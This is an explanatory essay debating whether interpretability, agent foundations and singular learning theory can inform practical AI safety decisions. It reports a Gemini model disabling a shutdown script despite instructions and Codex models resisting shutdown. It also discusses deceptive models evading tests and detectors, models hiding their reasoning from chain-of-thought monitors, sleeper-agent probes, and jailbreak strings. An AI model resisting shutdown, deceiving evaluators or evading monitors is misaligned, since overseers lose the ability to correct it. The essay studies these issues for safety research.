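# Can Alignment Theory Programs Show a Path to Practical Safety Decisions? The Critiques and the Replies

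## What a theory of impact claims, and the three programs in dispute

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their builders and users intend. Much of it is close to engineering. A company trains a model, tests it, finds a problem and trains it again. Other alignment researchers do basic research, hoping that a better understanding of learning machines will be useful later. Colleagues have made the same criticism of three of these basic programs, that nobody can say how their results would change what anyone does with a real AI system. The first, interpretability, is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. The second, agent foundations, is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents are and how they reason and choose. The third, singular learning theory, comes from statistics, and some researchers now apply it to how neural networks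 learn.

The dispute is over whole research programs. Individual projects often fail even in successful fields, and a single success may be luck, so one project's outcome doesn't settle whether a line of research will produce useful results.

### From a result to less harm

A *theory of impact* is an account of the steps by which a piece of research would reduce harm from AI. Charities use the phrase "theory of change" for much the same thing. *Theory of change*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), gives an example in which an organization hands out bednets, people in malarial areas sleep under them, fewer fall ill, and fewer die. The writer of such an account should start from the lives saved and work back to handing out the nets, asking at each step why one thing should cause the next and who has to act. The page warns against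 stopping early, for instance at more immunizations when the aim is better health. It also warns against combining several large events into one step, such as a government both introducing and enforcing a regulation. Stanford Impact Labs, in *Unlocking Research Potential*, similarly advises scholars to identify the people along the way who would need to do something differently.

For research on AI, the account has five links:

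- a result: someone proves a theorem, measures something or works out a mechanism
- a usable method: someone turns the result into a procedure that works on the systems people actually build, at a price they will pay
- a user: a particular person or body takes up the method, such as a company's safety team, an outside auditor, a regulator or a funder
- a changed decision: the user does something that they would not otherwise have done
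- less harm: the decision makes a bad outcome less likely or less severe.

The chances multiply along the chain. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the links before it held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. If one link's chance falls to 10% and the others stay at 80%, the total drops to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a critic needs only one weak link and why a defender may prefer to offer several separate chains.

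*Backchaining* means choosing research by reasoning backwards from a desired outcome to what someone must do now. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place), gives the example of a researcher who tests AI models for biological risk at a large AI company. The researcher wants nobody to build an unsafe superintelligence. That requires someone to make a critical decision at some point about regulating, training or deploying a dangerous system. The company will probably listen to its own testers sooner than to outsiders, and biological risk is serious enough that a bad result might stop a release, so a test that bears on that risk is worth running. According to the post, this reasoning depends most on the assumption that the company would slow down or add protections because of what its testers found. Someone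 who doubts this should see much less value in the job.

The post admits that no story this detailed will come true as written. Its test is only whether a researcher can imagine at least one concrete way for the work to help, and it calls failing that test a very bad sign.

### Results that change a decision

A *decision-relevant result* is a finding that would have led to a different decision about training, release, restrictions or funding if it had come out differently. Suppose a company checks, before releasing a model, whether the model can guide a novice toward a biological weapon. If it can, the company withholds the model or removes the dangerous knowledge; otherwise, it releases the model.

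A test is useful to the company's decision only if the decision depends on how the test comes out. Suppose the company puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. Releasing a harmless model is worth 10 units to it, releasing a dangerous one is worth −200, and withholding the model is worth 0 either way. Without a test, releasing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the company should withhold. With a perfect test, it can release the model only if it is harmless, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The test is therefore worth 9 units, which decision theorists call the value of information. If the company would release the model whatever the test found, the test would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

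Looking inside a model could in principle supply findings of this kind. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), a set of notes for a workshop of AI researchers, gives the example of an audit that searches a trained model for knowledge of bioweapons, or for signs that it behaves differently in training and in deployment. A developer who found either might discard the model or remove the part responsible. The notes add that even a rough method is useful if it finds a danger, but a search that finds nothing gives little reassurance unless it was extremely thorough. There may also be ways to get the same answer without understanding the model's internals. For example, a developer worried about manipulation could train a copy of the model to manipulate people and measure how good it gets.

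Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) takes a wider view of what research contributes to a decision. In its two-stage model, research produces assets, which later help somebody, such as a chief executive or a diplomat, to decide well. These assets include written answers to specific questions, as well as competent advisers, their credibility and their connections. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the research product, and thinks that people undervalue such assets in AI safety too. The figure is a personal estimate about governance, so it would be a mistake to apply it to research on mathematics or neural networks. Still, if he is roughly right, a program could do good through the people it trains even if none of its results changes a decision. A defender who makes this argument has to explain why those people needed to train in this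 program rather than another.

### The three programs

Training a neural network means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, until the network does its task well. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and nobody can simply read it off the numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the algorithm is. The "mechanistic" branch aims, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, a near-English outline of a program. In an early example, *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues traced how an image-recognition network builds detectors for curves out of simpler detectors for lines, and builds dog-head detectors over four layers. Large companies, nonprofits and universities all pursue the program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by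 Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT, among others. Advocates have proposed many paths to impact, and Nanda collected about twenty in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). A typical one is the audit, in which a developer trains a system, checks its insides for bad aims and deploys it only if confident that it is safe.

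Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how ideal or embedded agents reason and choose. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, as any real machine would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the program in the 2010s, and smaller groups also work on it. Dovetail, in *Pre-paradigmatic*, describes many of its research problems as "deconfusion" or finding definitions. Advocates worry that nobody can learn by trial and error from a superintelligent system that has escaped control, so they argue that some of the understanding must come beforehand, from theory. They add that theory can show what kinds of thing are possible. *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of radioactivity. Einstein's equation relating mass and energy suggested that the energy came from a loss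 of mass too small to measure at the time, which gave physicists a reason to keep looking. Advocates hope for something comparable about agents.

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over the possible settings and shifts it toward those that fit the data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the research organization Timaeus have since applied it to alignment. Much of the work concerns the learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution effectively is. The path to impact is through training data, which developers already choose to shape a model's behavior. SLT researchers hope to show how the data shape the loss landscape (the network's error at every parameter setting)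 and how the landscape shapes the algorithms the network learns. If they could then work backwards from a desired algorithm to the data that would produce it, developers could use training data to control a model's behavior much more precisely. Advocates call the idea of working backwards a hypothesis, and accept that success would not be enough to guarantee safety.

The three paths differ in how specific they are. The developer is the obvious user of an audit before release, and the obvious decision is whether to release. The SLT path identifies something a developer could change, but it depends on a reversal that nobody has carried out in general. For agent foundations, most of the links between a definition and somebody's decision are still unspecified.

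### Fields without a paradigm

Defenders of all this work often reply that it is "pre-paradigmatic". The word goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) and his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In a mature science, Kuhn argued, researchers share theories, instruments, values and, most importantly, exemplary solved problems, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. These exemplars, or paradigms, suggest new puzzles and ways to solve them, and provide the standard for judging a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a young field has none of this, so competing schools use different procedures and even different metaphysics, and spend much of their energy arguing with one another over fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that the others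 lose their followers to it.

Dovetail applies the term to agent foundations, and to alignment generally, because researchers broadly agree on the problems they face but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Olah and colleagues described interpretability the same way in 2020. Researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to judge results, with some wanting benchmarks and others wanting studies with human users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making small claims that could turn out false. For example, someone who understands a circuit, a small group of connected features, should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, adds that standard summary numbers can mislead in such a field because nobody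 yet knows which ones to trust.

Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) rejects the label. It argues that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm and has gone through two "waves" within it, the second of which recently entered a crisis. If that is right, supporters can no longer defend the program by saying that it has no standards yet.

Where the label fits, it explains why a program might have no agreed measure of progress, but it gives no reason to expect one later. Olah and colleagues themselves describe working without a paradigm as undesirable, a time when researchers struggle to be productive. In Kuhn's account, a field leaves this state when one school solves the puzzles that the others care about. That is a success within the science, and a field could achieve it without ever affecting a decision about an AI system.

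### Four complaints that critics run together

People who say that one of these programs "has no path to impact" may mean quite different things.

Critics may mean that the theory is false. For example, networks may not contain tidy algorithms, or real learning may depart too far from the Bayesian ideal. Experiments and proofs can at least partly settle this. In the meantime, a theory that nobody should yet believe may still be worth working on, a quality philosophers of science call pursuit-worthiness.

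A theory can also be true but irrelevant. A theorem about an agent with unlimited computing time may be correct but give an engineer nothing to apply to a language model. To answer this objection, a defender has to identify a method and someone who would decide differently because of it. More proofs or confirmed predictions would not be enough.

The complaint that a program is relevant but too late depends on when dangerous AI systems will arrive. Two people could agree about everything in the program, including how many years it needs, and still disagree about whether to fund it because one expects dangerous systems in three years and the other in thirty. The program's findings about networks or agents won't settle this disagreement by themselves, unless they bear on how fast AI will advance.

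Finally, a program may be useful but worth less than the alternatives. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* separates this from whether the work helps at all. Its example is talking to friends and family about the risk of extinction. Those conversations can influence public opinion, and through it politicians and international agreement, but the same hours might do more good in a meeting with an elected representative. A defender cannot answer this criticism by showing that the program has a real use, because the critic already grants that. The comparison depends on how much the next researcher or grant would achieve there rather than elsewhere. That can be less even for a program that fully deserves to exist, if enough people already work on it.

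## The case that interpretability does not lead to safety decisions

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Neel Nanda's 2022 list of ways interpretability might reduce risk and disagreed with most of its twenty entries. The list includes audits before release, better forecasts of later systems, regulations that rely on inspection, and trust between rival companies that can examine each other's models. In one entry, Nanda asks whether understanding a black box needs a theory of impact at all.

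Segerie argues that, whatever job someone gives interpretability, another method will probably do it better. He also thinks that the list gives one tool too many aims, and that someone who wants companies to coordinate should work on coordination. He claims that interpretability cannot do some of the jobs at all. He was writing about large networks such as GPT, and he didn't want the field to close. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to this style of argument because people can rarely imagine a breakthrough's uses before it happens.

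### Predicting what future systems will do

Nanda hoped that understanding a network's mechanisms would let researchers extrapolate to larger models, much as scientific laws allow extrapolation. His example was the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Models acquire induction heads abruptly, which suggests that other abilities may also appear suddenly during training.

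Segerie replies that behavioral tests had already revealed the jump. When researchers asked a model to copy a random series of tokens, it failed early in training and succeeded later. Examining the model's internals added only that the induction heads appeared at the same time. He says the same about "grokking", in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones. Researchers observed it first and explained it afterwards. To forecast future systems, he would rather read the latest conference papers.

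Interpretability has produced some surprises, though. One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* points to a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the network contains an internal record of the board, and that altering this record changes its predictions. Several theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect this. Segerie values the result for teaching, but thinks the network's skill at Othello should have been enough evidence. The finding helps theorists rule out some accounts of how networks learn, but it is still several steps short of a forecast that a developer could act on.

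### Auditing a model for deception

Segerie considers detecting deception the main motive for interpretability research. A deceptive model might behave well during training and testing because it has worked out that good behavior will get it released, and then pursue other aims. Behavioral tests might never catch this, so Nanda proposed looking for deception inside the network, and thought that examining even random parts of it might be enough.

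Segerie counters with the work of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who sorted interpretability tools into eight levels of difficulty. Only the top two offered some means of dealing with deceptive models. Segerie put the field at level two, with discouraging results already at level four. Hubinger also pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, and may still take the chance when it comes.

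If developers train a model by penalizing it whenever a detector finds a suspicious thought, they favor models that have no such thoughts, but also models whose suspicious thoughts the detector misses. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in a comment on Segerie's post that this problem applies to any technique for building aligned models. It certainly applies to behavioral tests, since a model trained on its failures may learn only to pass the test.

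Some skeptics go further and argue from cryptography that detection is impossible in principle. A network's intentions could be hidden so well that no feasible computation would distinguish them from harmless noise. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepts that such networks can exist, but he argues that training finds a special kind of algorithm, far less cryptic than the worst case. He compares these algorithms with ordinary software. No procedure can prove how every possible program will behave, but engineers do prove things about particular programs, including versions of the Linux kernel. This rebuts the claim of impossibility, but Vaintrob calls it a hard question whether an efficient enough method will arrive before the models that need it.

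An audit must also change what someone does. Segerie repeats Shah's older argument that if the model passes, it would have been safe without the audit, and if it fails, its developer holds it back while somebody less careful builds a similar one. A developer who finds a fault also has to understand it well enough to fix it, because a model rebuilt the same way will probably have the same fault. Segerie treats these as lesser difficulties. They apply equally to every test before release, including the tests for dangerous capabilities that he recommends.

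In his reply to Segerie, Hubinger stood by his pessimism about detecting deception with interpretability but said he considered the other methods even harder. He also described a use for interpretability that Segerie had left out. Safety evaluations may become the main tool of AI governance, and Hubinger thinks good ones will probably require interpretability. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* he distinguishes evaluating what a model can do from evaluating what it is trying to do. Behavioral tests are probably enough to evaluate capabilities but probably not alignment, since a deceptive model would behave well under test too. He would use both kinds of evaluation and require developers to understand their models better as the models grow more capable.

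A regulator or company could plausibly set the requirement Hubinger proposes and use it to decide whether a developer may proceed. But the requirement depends on tools that did not exist when he proposed it. Until such tools exist, anyone who set a strict requirement would have to stop development or waive the rule.

Even a working interpretability tool might fail to persuade anyone, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. When a model does something flagrantly bad, people can see what it did, and its developer may withdraw it or spend more on safety. Evidence that comes only from inside a model is unlikely to convince a broad audience. Hubinger most needs internal evidence when a model passes every behavioral test, which is when Greenblatt expects that evidence to be least persuasive. A company's own safety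 team might act on less evidence than a government or a board of directors would, so whether internal evidence is enough may depend on who has to decide.

### Listing every feature

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that represents something, such as a curve, a city or a lie. "Enumerative safety" is the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous abilities or intentions.

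Segerie thinks this is doomed, mainly because danger is not a property of single features. If inspectors find that channel 127 in layer 53 responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognizing weapons. The abilities people worry about, such as hacking or flattering users, draw on many features at once. A model's awareness of its own situation, for instance, probably involves features for the date, its location and what its users need. Removing those would make the model less useful.

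He also doubted that anyone could compile the list. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons (superposition). Thorough inspectors would therefore have to consider sets of neurons, and even 50 neurons form more than a quadrillion sets (2⁵⁰). Sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of features without searching every set, have since weakened this objection, but they don't solve the problem with the gun.

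Vaintrob concedes much of this point. He thinks complete understanding down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable, and hopes it won't be needed. An engineer checking a bridge can work with beams and loads and ignore the vibrations of individual crystals, because the small scale affects the large one only through quantities such as heat and strain. Networks may also separate into levels, with induction heads at a low level and grammar or chess positions at a higher one. Deception would be a high-level behavior. If only a few such behaviors are active at each token, software could check every token for deception with fairly little compute.

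This would avoid the objection to single features, because the software would check whole behaviors. But Vaintrob offers it as a plausible story, and says he gives none of his stories more than a 50% chance. He would accept a method that rests on an unproven separation of scales if it happened to work. That is a lot to ask of a developer deciding on release, because a clean result would reassure only someone who already believed in the separation.

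### Reverse engineering and the share of performance explained

Segerie asks what form a complete description of a network's algorithm would take. He thinks readable program code with GPT-4's abilities would be dangerous because people could optimize it. If the description were a map showing that the model can write code and hack, an ordinary capabilities test would have shown the same. A diagram of circuits would soon become too complicated to follow.

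He gives two examples of that last problem. The first comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that was already tiny by 2023 standards. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers traced the circuit that produces this answer. Roughly, some components detect that "John" has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one to the output. Segerie estimates that it would take a three-hour video to explain the circuit and the method. Yet this work explains only why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" for a single token, and not why those two names are the candidates in the first place.

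His second example is a test of induction heads in a two-layer model by a method called causal scrubbing. Researchers state a hypothesis about which parts of a computation matter, replace the activity that should be irrelevant with activity from other inputs, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not drop. After refining their hypothesis four times, the researchers recovered 86% of the loss, the standard measure of a language model's error. If, hypothetically, the loss were 2 in the intact model and 3 with everything relevant scrambled, an 86% recovery would bring it to 2.14. The researchers did not expect to reach hypotheses that were fully specific or fully understandable to humans.

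Greenblatt argued in the comments on Segerie's post that recovering 86% is a very poor result, although it may sound nearly complete. He meant mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense, which starts from small components and builds upwards, and he thought it probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. By his standard, researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training put into it. This means, roughly, that someone could use the explanations to build an AI as good as the original would have been if trained with 90% of the computing power.

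That standard is strict because a model reaches most of its performance with a small fraction of its training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss falls by a tenth each time compute grows tenfold. Training with a tenth of the compute would then raise the loss by only about 11%, and training with 90% of it would raise the loss by about 0.5%. An explanation can therefore reproduce most of a model's performance and still miss nearly everything the model learned in the last nine-tenths of its training. Greenblatt put the share of loss to be explained at well above 99%. Work on curve detectors in image networks had explained about 50%, which he guessed corresponded to well under 10% of what those detectors had learned. Researchers' explanations typically performed worse than far smaller models, even though the researchers had chosen which parts to explain.

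The explanation would also be very long. Greenblatt guessed that human concepts might make it up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would still be 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages, even at one bit per parameter and ten bits per word. Someone would then have to combine all this to answer a question such as whether the model is deceptive.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, read Segerie's post to see whether it would talk him out of interpretability, and said it mostly hadn't. He thought much of it amounted to saying that existing work was unimpressive, and people could do better work. He has a point, because poor results so far don't prove that a theory of impact is wrong. They do affect how long success is likely to take. Vaintrob considers slow progress the most important of the general criticisms, and thinks it very likely that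 extremely strange AI will arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception. He still sees a real chance that modest extensions of existing methods will be enough. He compares the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when experimenters kept finding new regularities in atoms without knowing which were fundamental.

Greenblatt's argument does not apply to "top-down" interpretability. A top-down method might look for a pattern in the network's overall activity that correlates with lying, without working out the circuit that produces it. He thought such methods had a clearer route to usefulness because they don't need to explain everything.

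### New tools for other methods

Segerie had asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what their interpretability teams expected to achieve. Shah replied for himself, not for his company or its interpretability team. He described interpretability work mainly as a bet on creating new "affordances", things researchers become able to do and can then build into alignment methods.

One of his examples is debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If researchers can tell automatically what topics a model is internally considering, each debater can criticize the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to cross-examination. Interpretability might also reveal which consideration an answer depends on, so that testers could design situations that mislead the model about that consideration.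 After an accident, investigators might use interpretability to find out whether the cause was deception, a badly specified goal or ignorance.

Redwood Research had already tried something similar. It trained a classifier to recognize descriptions of injury, then gave people a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's verdict. They used the tool to rewrite sentences until the classifier made a mistake, and Redwood trained the classifier on those mistakes. After this training, people with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a new mistake instead of 13, according to the appendix of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Redwood had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. The highlighting tool is far simpler than anything in mechanistic interpretability, so its modest success is weak evidence of what a detailed account of circuits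 would add.

Shah did not plan daily work backwards from these uses, because he thought it was too hard to predict what would be possible after several more years. He had become less keen on tracing circuits by hand, since those projects kept applying familiar techniques. He preferred practical tasks such as fixing a fault in a model, even where another method might work better, because researchers who misunderstand the model will fail at such tasks. A funder can expect a program to succeed at this kind of task without asking for a complete account of its path to impact.

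### Possible harm, and better uses of the same people

Segerie suspected that interpretability might make things worse. A better understanding of networks may be easier to use for building more powerful ones than for overseeing them, because developers have clear measures of capability but not of safety. He cited a method for making models run faster that closely resembles the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. He also feared a false sense of control. Researchers had already found that many popular methods for showing which parts of an image drive a network's output were generally misleading, and companies could use attractive pictures of a model's insides to make risky work look responsible.

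His more durable argument is that too many people work on interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as those on other technical topics. Segerie admitted that he had steered too many students toward the field himself. He wished more of them had worked on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, demonstrations of deception that would alarm the public, and the technical work behind regulation. A recent organizer of ARENA answered that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and didn't have to reduce risk directly. Ngo disagreed with most of the post but conceded that, on Segerie's numbers, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

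Shah thought that if aligning powerful systems is a less promising goal than delaying them, the argument against interpretability also applies to most other alignment research. Segerie largely agreed. He put coordination and a culture of safety first, and also aimed for a pause in AI development if alignment made no significant progress. A reader who rejects that strategy can discount much of his argument about priorities, but his technical objections don't depend on the strategy.

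### The record by an engineer's standard

Stephen Casper's *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from 2023, asks what someone building a real system could do with interpretability tools. Segerie drew heavily on it. Casper complains that researchers pick favorable examples, concentrate on toy problems, rely too much on human labor and seldom combine their techniques. Practitioners hardly use the results. Segerie adds the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers needed to filter out forbidden content. They used a simple measure of each image's similarity to a list of forbidden concepts, and blocked the image if the score was too high.

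Casper mainly asks that people judge every kind of solution by the same standard. In 2023 other researchers found strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training, without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspects that the safety community would have been very excited about the same attack if interpretability researchers had found it. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Casper added that people had been making similar promises for more than seven years, with too few successes to justify the effort. This is a useful answer to people who defend interpretability research as young, because that defense weakens every year.

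Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a newer version of this complaint in May 2025 in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. In passages that *SAE vs. RepE* quotes, they call the returns from a decade of substantial effort "roughly nonexistent". By then they could cite Google DeepMind's decision to give its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. They want funders and researchers to be more hesitant to prioritize mechanistic interpretability over other AI research.

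Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models. They favor representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across a network, instead of neurons or circuits, as the basic units of study. Greenblatt similarly prefers top-down methods. These critics reject the idea that safety should wait for an explanation built up from the smallest parts, so much of their criticism would not apply to a program that gave up that idea.

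### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. Segerie thought this text was much easier to monitor than a model's internals. He expected the first AI systems of roughly human level to reason mostly in English, because a plan to do great harm would be too complicated to work out in a single forward pass, the run through the network's layers that produces one token. He gave about a 60% chance that such systems would have what Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, called translucent thoughts. Roger had given 20%. Segerie also wanted developers and regulators to make this more likely, for instance by training models to reason in small explicit steps.

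*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it must produce a token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require this longer reasoning, so a monitor could catch the plan in the text.

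The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends monitoring a model's written reasoning as one safeguard among several. It warns that a monitor will miss harms that need no complex reasoning, that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions, and that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor reasoning through later design choices. Hubinger was skeptical of this monitoring from the start because a model need not write down its deception in any legible form. In September 2026, OpenAI said the monitoring had become less reliable with its model GPT-6 Astra.

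Segerie's comparison was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now. A monitor that reads English still takes fewer resources than a map of circuits, and a developer can use it today. But his claim that other methods will usually do better depends on those methods continuing to work, and this one may be getting weaker. If it does weaken, people will have more reason to want interpretability, but a network's internals will be just as hard to read.

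### Segerie's later review

Segerie later assessed his own claims for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023 posts. He was still glad he had written the critique, though he now thought some of it was wrong.

| Claim in 2023 | Chance he later gave that he had been right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | over 90% |
| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | over 90% |
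| Researchers should spread out over more kinds of work | over 90% |
| Interpretability creates a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Other methods will probably do any given job better | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Listing a model's features is not feasible | 30–70% |
| Success could do harm by advancing capabilities | 10–30% |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | under 10% |

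He gave up most of his argument about harm, because interpretability had not significantly helped anyone build more capable models. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, but he still couldn't see how to turn a list of features into an argument that a model is safe. He expected that an autoencoder would show no feature for deception if the model had a hidden trigger for bad behavior and the trigger never appeared in the autoencoder's training data.

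He thought "out of reach" was a little too strong for deception, but noted that the first major audits had relied on prompting and on studying behavior. He also credited a study of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Researchers extracted concepts from the network that were new to skilled human players and taught the players to use them. This may have been hard to do any other way, although it has no direct bearing on safety.

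Segerie also regretted having dismissed the value of simply understanding models better. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional ones on a realistic task other than interpretability itself. He was more hopeful about controlling models through their internal representations. Researchers at Anthropic had trained simple probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect "sleeper agents". These are models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probes had worked surprisingly well, and he wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

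## How interpretability researchers answered: measured usefulness or continued ambition

Segerie had criticized Neel Nanda's list of uses for interpretability entry by entry. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, came to agree with part of the criticism. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushed companies to release systems at or above human level. He still expected interpretability to be useful as one imperfect safeguard among several.

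His team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was now working on safety problems where it could measure whether a method helped. The same month, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the old goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team wants fewer steps between a result and its use, while Gao accepts more steps because he thinks complete understanding would be worth far more.

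### Starting from a problem and a test

A project in the DeepMind team's style usually starts from a "North Star", a goal that would leave the world better prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do). These goals tend to concern future systems that nobody can study yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable test on an existing model. They should ask whether success on the test would convince them that they were closer to the goal, and choose another test if it wouldn't.

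For example, the team wants to be able to find out how well aligned future models are. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so one goal is to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to suppress this behavior in a current model that shows it.

Another project dealt with training data that contain a misleading cue nobody can realistically remove. The proxy task was to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the DeepMind team supervised, tried several methods that failed before finding one that worked, which was to block the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. This method can also prevent "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in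 general.

Researchers can do well on a proxy task without achieving the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could pass the test without achieving the goal.

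The team's rule for choosing methods, "method minimalism", is to try the simplest ones first. Researchers begin by changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe, or steering the model (adding something to its internal activity to push it toward a chosen behavior). They use complicated methods, or invent new ones, only after these fail.

The team followed this rule when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving math problems on a computer that would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looked like the self-preservation that safety researchers worry about, but the model's chain of thought suggested it was confused about which took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When the researchers wrote in the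 prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the project there, without looking inside the network.

Nanda told Wiblin that reassuring findings like this one also matter. Decision makers are more likely to believe the safety team's warnings if the team also tells them when an alarming demonstration is harmless. The explanation may not hold for every model, though. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

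Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but for a limited time. The DeepMind team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. At the end, the researchers look for an objective test of what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or allow one extension of fixed length. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly this way when they compared a reasoning model with the simpler model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. This suggested that the simpler model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. The researchers tested the idea by generating text with the simpler model and using the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination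 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

### The sparse autoencoder results

The team adopted these rules largely because of its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it spent much of 2024 studying. An SAE takes the list of numbers x that records a model's internal activity at one point, and approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each d is a direction the SAE has learned, each f is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Training favors a small error and few features active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would then stand for one concept a person could recognize.

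They mostly judged SAEs by their error for a given number of active features. The DeepMind team later decided that it didn't know how to interpret this measure. An error of zero would be excellent but seemed unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error would make possible.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, most of them members of the team, reported a test on the practical problem of recognizing when a user intends harm. Using Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, they compared a baseline linear probe with probes that could use only a few SAE features. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and learns the weights from labeled examples. They expected the linear probe to do better on the kinds of prompts it had trained on, because it could use any pattern in the data. But some of those patterns would be accidental, so they predicted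 that a probe using only a few meaningful concepts would do better on new kinds of prompts.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. The test prompts included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

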